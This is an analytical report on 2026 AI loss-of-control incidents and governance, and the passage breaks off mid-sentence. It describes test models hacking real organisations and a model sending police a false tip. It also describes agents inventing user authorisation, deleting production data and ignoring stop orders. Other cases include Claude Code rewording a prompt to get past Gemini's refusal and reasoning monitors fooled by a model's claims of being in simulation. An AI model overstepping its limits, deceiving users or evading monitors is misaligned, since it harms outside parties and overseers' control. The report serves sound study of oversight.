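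- An unreleased research model broke into one company's systems and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on, so the good ending may have been luck.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it changed its mind in September. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had coordinated with others, hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

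When Anthropic ran new monitors over the transcripts, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true. This is the most troubling result for AI control. As far as anyone can tell, the model wasn't trying to deceive a monitor, and one that was trying would presumably do better. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, which is a reason to prefer them for tests like these.

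OpenAI's models also went beyond the limits of tests run by outside organizations. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test at Irregular, where the internet connection was again open by mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute had given models internet access on purpose so they could download tools. It found 19 cases in which models went beyond the test's limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. The institute noticed on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour.

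Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further, milder cases that had little practical effect, several of them on US government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on live web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police filter treated the message as spam. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic didn't discover the tip for more than two months, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

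| Incident (2026) | Where the model was running | Who could have stopped it | Who suffered harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI | Hugging Face, some of its users and a customer of another cloud service |
| Break-in of 19 July | OpenAI's research environment | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Test environment built by Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | Outside organisations that Anthropic has not named |
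| Claude Opus 4.7 | Test environment built by Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | A company that lost records and user data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Test environment built by Irregular | Anthropic, Irregular and the public registry that hosted the software | A security company, and the owners of other systems that ran the software |
| Anthropic's research model | Test environment built by Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | One company |
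| OpenAI model in a hacking test | Irregular's test environment | Irregular | The owner of a website |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | UK AI Security Institute's test network | The institute | No known damage, but unauthorised use of outside accounts and services |
| False police tip, July | Anthropic's internal testing, on live websites | Anthropic | Philadelphia police |

### Did they all begin in internal deployment?

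Pistillo and colleagues write that the first real-world incidents of "bounded" loss of control happened in 2026. By their account, all of the incidents began in internal deployment, and together they involved every leading AI company. Their references include news reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI hacked one. If their account is right, the incidents are strong evidence that the danger begins inside the developer.

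"All" is too strong, because the UK institute neither trained nor owned the models it was testing. It contained the problem six days before OpenAI heard about it on 3 August, so containment depended on the institute's monitoring. In Irregular's tests, the developers shared responsibility with a contractor. Even the attack on Hugging Face fits awkwardly, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not using them for its own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems in operational use, not those still in development. The clearest case of internal use in that sense is a minor one from October's disclosures, in which Mythos 5, while a researcher at Anthropic was using it, took public data from a state agency without paying the fee.

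"Bounded" may also overstate the harm. On the scale Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025, a bounded event causes more than about $1.4 billion of damage. Stolen credentials, limited private data and some deleted records seem closer to a "deviation", although the attack on Hugging Face could have gone much further.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. Every incident in the table happened while a developer, or a tester working with one, was running the model, and none happened in ordinary customer use. They had also switched off safeguards that customers get, in order to measure the model's full capabilities, which makes isolating the test environment far more important. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The remedies therefore also focus on the labs. Anthropic's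 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

A lab's security needs to cover its suppliers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the breaches as a problem in the supply chain for AI tests, after summing them up as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". A developer with excellent security of its own could still have had the incidents at Irregular. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners that test unreleased models without safeguards, which is still a form of lab security.

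Outsiders' defences are harder to fit into the lab-centred view. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI got in touch. The software registry automatically removed the Mythos 5 package after about an hour. These defences limited damage that the developers had failed to prevent. Others did not work. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. Better defences across the internet would have reduced the harm from every incident that reached it, whoever was running the model.

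The list of incidents may also be skewed towards the big developers, which keep detailed records and have the resources to search them. Anthropic, for example, used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out. A hospital or small software firm that uses an agent presumably has no comparable records or review. If its agent broke into a company that didn't notice, perhaps nobody would ever find out. On the other hand, customers' versions of these models come with safeguards that the tests lacked, and Anthropic found that the misuse classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents from July. The absence of reported cases among deployers is therefore weak evidence that the danger lies only in the labs, since it could mean that ordinary use is safer, that nobody is looking, or both.

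### What the law requires inside a company

Most of these events took place before the model configuration involved was sold or released, and product rules usually don't apply until then. Kwon and Casper studied the main American and European laws and proposals as they stood in January 2026 and found several kinds of gaps. It is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. Assessments happen at fixed points, while a company can change an internal system every day. Regulators also cannot easily discover which internal systems exist, because those systems have no customers to complain about them.

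California and New York have gone furthest. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models and to send the state a summary every quarter. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the law protects certain employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires quarterly summaries. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and makes them register with the state, but it does not protect whistleblowers. Both laws rely on undefined terms such as "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law provides for independent checks of what a company reports.

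Neither law is likely to have changed what happened in July. The main attack took less than a week, and a quarterly summary would have described it afterwards. A 72-hour deadline is stricter, but it helps only once a company has recognised that something serious has happened. OpenAI's staff looked into the 27 June alert and let the test continue, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. The laws might still improve behaviour indirectly if companies expect to have to explain decisions like OpenAI's in June.

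There are fewer federal rules. Kwon and Casper found that the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let regulators demand code and model weights, but that they could enforce it only after a system's release. Two later bills would go further. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's announcement, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI, and the FRONTIER Act would give similar powers to the Secretary of Commerce. Neither bill had become law by November.

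California has tested existing law by suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state filed its case on 16 November and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Intent would be a problem for a hacking prosecution. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence depends on knowingly breaking into a system, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. California's argument seems to avoid this problem because it concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen. The observation in May and the alert in June would help the state. OpenAI could reply that the agents relied on previously unknown flaws in other companies' software.

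In the European Union, the dispute is about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. They regard the main exemption as narrow because it applies only to systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Some lawyers disagree and argue that a research exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). In the attack on Hugging Face, the exemption could cover one model but not another. The model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, which gives some support for exempting it. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was selling that model to customers.

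On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers could be made to disclose

Nearly everything known about the July attack comes from OpenAI or from investigators it invited. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for details and that it had promised a technical report without giving a date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* describes a similar request from Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who also wanted $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published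 its report on 26 August, but a less forthcoming company could have disclosed much less.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers report more regularly on the capabilities of the models they use internally, what those models do, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. For example, a company would say whether its agents typically run for minutes or days without human direction, what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors. Such details could help competitors or reveal to a misaligned model how its safeguards work, so the researchers propose that companies publish only summaries and give the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

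Their proposal covers models that do sensitive work for a developer, such as writing training code or running evaluations of other models. It doesn't clearly cover a prototype that is itself being evaluated, and a prototype of that kind led the attack on Hugging Face. Any disclosure rule written with the 2026 incidents in mind would need to include models under test and the outside firms that test them.

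Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a common reporting standard. One of their measures is the total time from an agent's action to the company's fix. They suggest that a sudden rise in this time could warn a government that a company's reviewers can no longer cope. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the June alert and the decision to shut the test down, with a partial fix in between. This figure would have been alarming, but useful only if a regulator had seen it in early July.

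METR has proposed independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, these would establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this than its six days at OpenAI did. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. But it is voluntary, and Anthropic is a large developer that had already found its own incidents. An organisation that rents a model and never checks its logs would not know of any incidents to report.

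## Models used by many organisations through an API

Most organisations that run AI agents pay to use a model that a developer trained, often through another company's software product. A developer can both watch and stop the agents it uses internally. When customers run agents on its model, these abilities are divided between at least two organisations, and they can all miss some kinds of harm.

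### What each side can see

The developer sees the customer's account, the text the customer sends and the model's replies, including any requests to use a tool. Because it serves many customers, it can spot the same odd behaviour in several accounts. But it usually can't tell whether a routine-looking action is wrong for a particular business.

The customer knows which systems the agent can reach, what staff asked for and what happened to the records afterwards. But it can't inspect the weights or the training, and it may see little of the model's reasoning. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) points out that many organisations that rent a model lack the access that developer-style safeguards require.

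Control is divided further when a software company sits between the model's developer and the business using the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. One was HubSpot's Breeze, which lets a business create agents by filling in templates. It runs only on OpenAI's models, and the business decides which actions need a person's approval. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a "joint product" of the platform and the business, neither of which fully controls or sees the other's part.

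The index also gives some idea of how well customers can stop and monitor agents. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four had none despite running autonomously. Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent at once. For 12 agents, customers got no usage monitoring, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and didn't test the products, so a company may have safeguards that it never described. The figures are also a year old. Still, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, which leaves prospective customers with little information for judging how safe a product is.

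### A hospital's scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling agent from a software company that built it on a model accessed through an API. The agent can read referrals, move appointments, message patients and close a referral if the patient no longer wants it. A clerk has to confirm each closure. A manager asks the agent to bring the heart clinic's waiting list below 400 patients by the end of the month.

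The developer receives an ordinary administrative request among a vast number of others, and the software company sees a customer using its product as intended, so neither would be alarmed. Only the manager, or a colleague who knows the clinic, could notice that the agent can meet the target without anyone seeing a doctor.

The agent works out that the quickest way to shorten the list is to close the referrals of patients who haven't answered a message. The developer's automated monitors might scan this reasoning, but monitors that look for hacking or weapons aren't designed to flag it. Someone at the hospital would see the problem immediately if the product showed them the plan and they had time to read it. Ten of the agents in the index showed a detailed record of actions with the model's reasoning, and six more showed a summary of the reasoning.

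Next, the agent records confirmations that no clerk gave and closes 60 referrals. The hospital or the software company could have prevented this without access to the model, by requiring a login that only clerks have before a referral can be closed. If each assumed that the agent would follow the rule, the closures go through and are logged as approved by a clerk. The developer may have the false confirmations in its traffic, but it doesn't know who at the hospital is allowed to approve what.

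The waiting list looks better for several weeks, so the harm doesn't show in the hospital's own figures. Then a family doctor rings to ask what happened to a patient. The hospital can stop the agent and reopen the referrals, although some patients will have got worse. It may record the episode as a software fault and tell nobody. If it tells the developer, the developer can search other accounts for the same behaviour and correct the model, neither of which the hospital can do.

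The hospital had the best chance of preventing the harm, but the developer is best placed to stop it from happening again. Tighter security at the developer would have done little to protect the first patients, because the developer's staff could have read the whole exchange without recognising anything wrong. Better training of the model might have helped. The developer therefore still has a lot of influence over what happens in the hospital, but it exercises most of that influence before the hospital signs a contract.

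Someone who thinks the main danger is inside the developer can reply that each customer grants its agent only narrow powers. The scheduling agent can't access the model's weights and has no part in training a successor. HubSpot's agents likewise work mostly on a company's own databases and tools, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox. This reply seems right for a single hospital, so a takeover is unlikely to begin there. It is less convincing for a bank or an electricity grid, where even an agent with a narrow job could do great damage. It also assumes that agents stay within their permissions.

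### Incidents in ordinary use

Agents in ordinary use have not always done so. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for cases that users had posted on the social network X. They collected about 3.4 million posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI along with a word suggesting scheming or a shocked reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They used a cheap language model to discard about 95% of the posts, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for how strong and credible the evidence was. They kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

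An agent running on Claude invented a message from its user authorising it to publish a website, published it, and then insisted that the user had written the message. Another agent gave itself permission to change files it was only supposed to read. An agent with access to someone's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the owner repeatedly told it to stop.

These examples vary a lot in how much they resemble scheming. The researchers counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes open disobedience. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, and none received a 9. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package. When the volunteer who maintains it rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions,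 which weren't designed to produce such behaviour.

The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the five months, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. The rise is therefore not easily explained by more talk about misbehaving AI, but it could be due to more use of agents, since several popular agent products came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figure for how often people used agents without incident, so they can't say whether a typical agent became more likely to misbehave.

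A later count is harder to interpret. According to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds, recorded over 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June. As Eastern Eye describes it, the Observatory uses essentially the same definition as the earlier study. If the two counts are comparable, June's total was well below the 319 incidents recorded in the month to mid-March, and July's was about the same as that earlier figure. News of the attack on Hugging Face also broke in July, which may have made people more likely to report strange behaviour.

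Some of the harm was serious for the people involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted an organisation's entire production system, including two and a half years of students' submissions. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth of tokens to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage after a coding agent decided to delete and rebuild part of its systems. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incident, and they point out that the worst cases are the hardest to attribute to scheming, since an agent can also delete a database because it misunderstood an instruction.

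Fake screenshots can distort the results, and so can users who leave out the part of a conversation that explains the model's behaviour. The scoring model agreed with people more closely than two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that test used only 52 posts. The sample also leans heavily towards programmers. A hospital can't post patients' records on X, so the sample would almost certainly miss an incident like the invented one.

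Despite these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that agents overstep their limits outside developers' tests. Released models with their usual safeguards have ignored instructions and deceived users in ordinary work, which is a good reason for deployers to monitor their agents and restrict their permissions. The study is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe could start with a deployer, because nothing in the collection looks like an attempt to gain lasting power. The collection would also miss a careful schemer, since the method depends on users noticing. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities, and the incident counts give little reason to think otherwise.

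### The same flaw in thousands of organisations

A failure that is manageable in one hospital can be much worse if it happens in every hospital at once. Nearly all the agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one unusual situation or malicious instruction can make all the agents that share a model fail in the same way. The mistake can then look reliable because the agents agree.

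Some arithmetic shows why this matters even if a shared model is no more error-prone than a mixture of models. Suppose *N* hospitals each have a probability *p* of a serious failure in a given month, and the correlation between any two hospitals' failures is *r*. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies from month to month, is

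√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*))

If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of failure in a given month, the average is ten failures a month. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so nearly every month is close to the average. If the correlation between any two hospitals' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 32. Most months would then have few or no failures, and a few months would have far more than ten. If hundreds of hospitals failed at once, they could not send their patients to neighbouring hospitals, as they could if only ten failed.

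Using several suppliers should reduce the correlation, though perhaps by less than customers hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' answers were more correlated with one another than with the correct answers. The effect was stronger for larger models and for models from the same company. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different suppliers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, so counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a system is.

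*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) used simulated financial markets and reports that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar mistakes than two weak models from the same company. When the simulation fed the agents misleading information, the market's tracking error was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. Adding agents didn't remove the problem, because shared errors don't cancel out.

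The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether it matters that models come from the same company, perhaps because they measured different kinds of error. In both, stronger models tended to fail more alike, which is a concern if every developer is building stronger models. But the market study leaves open whether the pattern occurs in other fields. Traders all react to the same prices, while scheduling agents in separate hospitals have no shared input quite like that.

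*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against assuming that shared algorithms are dangerous just because a single crop can fail completely. It questions whether a shared algorithm makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same person. Simultaneous failure is a different concern, but the caution partly applies to it too. If the shared model is much better than the alternatives, each hospital is less likely to have a failure, which could justify some extra correlation between failures.

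The lab-centred view is strongest when it comes to fixing shared flaws. A developer that learns of the hospital's problem can correct its model for every customer, or withdraw it, so thousands of deployers benefit from one company's competence. Staufer and colleagues add that when deployers depend on a few models, outside evaluators can concentrate on those.

But withdrawing a model disrupts customers, and the disruption grows as they come to depend on it. If a developer switched off a model that a thousand hospitals used for scheduling, they would all lose scheduling at once, which is the kind of simultaneous failure the developer wants to prevent. Keeping an older version ready, or being able to disable one function at a time, would help. The developer also has to be willing to withdraw the model. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after a severe alert, even though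 no customer depended on it. Cutting off thousands of paying customers on similarly unclear evidence would be a much harder decision.

Another reply is that customers usually get weaker models than the ones a developer uses internally, though releasing models earlier, as Lifland advises, would narrow this gap. The gap is a good reason to expect the first model capable of a takeover to appear inside a developer. But it offers little protection against flaws like the scheduling agent's, which don't require much ability. The gap also doesn't last. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol when that model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so customers' copies differed from the attacking models more in their safeguards than in their ability.

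### Agents from different developers

Models from different developers might behave unacceptably in combination even if each behaved acceptably by itself. In one incident in the collection from X, Claude Code was trying to transcribe a video and asked Google's Gemini to help. Gemini refused, so Claude Code rewrote the request to say that it was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Google's records would show an ordinary accessibility request and Anthropic's would show its agent rewording a prompt, so only the user had the full picture. The stakes were trivial, but the records would be split in the same way in a serious incident.

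Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case of this in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any task people routinely do, might arrive as a "patchwork" of agents that each lack some of the necessary skills, whereas most safety research expects a single system made by one institution. In their example, an agent given a financial report to produce has a second agent find the news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. No single agent could have produced the report. If enough agents could find and hire one another in this way, the network might become generally capable without anyone deciding to build such a system, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

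When harm comes from interaction between agents, a developer that tested each agent before release would find nothing dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "problem of many hands", in which so many agents contribute to an outcome that nobody can say which was responsible. Economists have shown that pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by reacting to the market, without communicating. Interaction caused real harm in the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values. Like Gruetzemacher, Tomašev and colleagues want automatic circuit-breakers to halt such cascades among agents.

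Their hypothesis is explicitly about a future network. It depends partly on businesses using many cheap specialist models because the strongest model costs too much for most tasks. If one company's model became both far better and cheap, businesses would have less reason to assemble a patchwork, and the lab-centred view would be more plausible. Recent incidents also offer little support for the patchwork hypothesis. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, concludes that agents which are safe individually often don't make a safe group, and cites three cases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, Anthropic's agents jointly pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code, and hackers divided a campaign among several Claude agents so that safeguards would miss it. The conclusion is plausible, but in each case all the agents ran on one developer's models, so that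 developer was in a position to see the whole pattern. It would not have been if the agents had come from several companies.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because regulators can watch transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. They propose that agents trade in a controlled market, partly closed off from the internet. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and a permanent record of its actions. Insurers would charge more for riskier agents. Liability would follow company law, which holds a firm liable for what its employees do together. This would suit a group of agents run by one business, but it is less clear who would be liable for a loose network with hundreds of owners.

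Existing agents are a long way from such a market. They mostly work on the open internet, and 21 of the 30 in the index had no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI. Only seven published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary web browsers. The plan also relies on several layers of protection that don't all fail together. If AI models do much of the checking in each layer, the research on shared errors suggests the layers might not fail independently.

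Withdrawing a model would also be less effective in a network of agents from several developers. If one developer cut off its own agents, the others would keep running, and the network might lose agents that had been restraining them. To stop the whole network, several competitors would have to act together, probably under government orders, and even they could not switch off agents that run on downloaded weights.

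## Open weights and copies no developer can recall

Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer can no longer recall a model, monitor its use or filter its answers once it has published the weights. The developer can still publish a repaired version, but nobody has to install it. Old copies work for as long as someone has the hardware to run them, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

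### What publication gives up

Some of a commercial model's safeguards, such as filters and monitors, run on the developer's servers and don't come with the downloaded weights. Others, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack, are trained into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, names careful filtering of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

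Filtering works better for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, than for general skills. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out that the coding ability that makes a model valuable is also useful for attacks. An agent without planning and programming skills would hardly be worth publishing.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model helped with offensive hacking tasks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

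Because a developer cannot reverse the release of an open model, testing beforehand matters more than it does for a model the developer hosts. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who warned Canadian parliamentarians that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but not that it is safe. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with its open model gpt-oss-120b. On one test of practical biological knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's frontier closed models. Other leading open models did about as well.

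Developers often judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already obtain. Each release may look acceptable by that standard, while a long series of them adds a lot of risk that no single developer is held responsible for.

Open weights also have advantages for control. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can record all of the model's reasoning, keep patients' data in the building and keep using the model if the developer withdraws it. It also has access to the weights, which organisations renting a model lack, so a competent security team might control an open model better than a rented one. But these measures protect only that hospital, and nobody can make other holders of the weights take the same care or even find out who they are.

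### Theft, distillation and independent rivals

Even if a leading developer doesn't publish its weights, similar capability can reach outsiders if someone steals the weights, if a rival trains on the model's answers, or if a rival builds a comparable model and publishes it. Lab security affects these three routes very differently.

A thief who copies the weights gets the exact model immediately, even if the developer has never released it. The security measures that stop a scheming model from copying itself out of the company also obstruct hackers and disloyal employees. A thief might not publish the weights, though. A government that published stolen weights would lose its advantage and might reveal the theft. Theft may therefore be more likely to give the model one more secret user, perhaps with fewer safeguards, than to make it publicly available.

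Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. A developer can find and close accounts that collect answers in bulk, but its business is selling answers, and a patient rival can make its requests look like ordinary use. The law gives limited help. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, explains that developers complain of broken terms of service rather than copyright infringement because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. A developer can close this route completely until release by keeping a model internal, since outsiders cannot distil a model whose answers they never see.

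Observers disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. Less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared in July, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts doubted the claim that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly explains part of K3's performance, but nowhere near all of it. He attributes many of K3's gains to its size. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model up to then. Its preliminary score on a broad capability index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That is some evidence against a sudden gain from copying Fable,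 although earlier models on that trend may have benefited from distillation too.

If rivals make most of their progress on their own, the leading developer's security cannot stop it. A company could secure its weights perfectly, catch everyone who tries to distill its models and control every internal agent, and a rival would still release a comparable model for download some months later. That rival could also be a company outside China, such as Amazon, which released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

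### How far behind the open models are

The number of months matters because it limits how long a leading developer can be the only one with a given capability. In early 2026 the usual figure was six months to a year, which Zhang traces to the research group Epoch AI and to the *International AI Safety Report*. Newer estimates range from about three to eight months, and much of the difference comes from the methods used.

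Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simple measure of the lag. He counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open model's score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until a better open model comes out, so a figure taken on a release day makes open models look closer than they usually are.

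Epoch AI avoids this by averaging. For every day *t* from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and calculated

lag(*t*) = *t* − *s*

where *s* is the most recent date on which the best model of the time was not significantly better than that open model. This test is generous to the open model. The researchers recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, it was six.

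Government evaluators have concentrated on hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the AI Security Institute found open-weight models trailed frontier models by about four months on separate tasks and about seven on a simulated attack on a company network. The institute considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. CAISI tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, across several fields and found a lag of roughly eight months, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

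Two more estimates come from the autumn. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch AI's methods to hacking alone. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of task they complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

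| Estimate | Date (2026) | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | Spring | DeepSeek V4 Pro in several fields | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
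| Raschka | 3 December | Combined index | 93 days |

These estimates disagree on the trend. The AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025. CAISI saw Chinese models falling further behind. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months for the period between January 2023 and October 2025. Raschka's figures for release days show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. A claim that open models are rapidly catching up or falling behind depends on the measure used.

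The true gap is probably somewhat larger than most of these numbers. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and every method in the table measures from when outsiders can first test a model, which leaves out the months of internal use before that. The gap could also be smaller than the AI Security Institute's estimate, because the institute didn't tune the open models for its tests and may have underestimated them.

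A lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. Mowshowitz remarks that the lag is shorter than before but that "the months are denser now". NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

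A wide gap is only partly reassuring, however. A level of ability that is dangerous in anyone's hands remains just as dangerous after the best closed models have moved far beyond it. The lag is then the time everyone else has to prepare before open models reach that level.

### Chips, licences and the next year's lag

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, but they are short of computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS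 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

Some arithmetic shows what that would do to the lag. If a developer releases an open model every *G* months, and each is *L* months behind on the day it comes out, the average lag over time is

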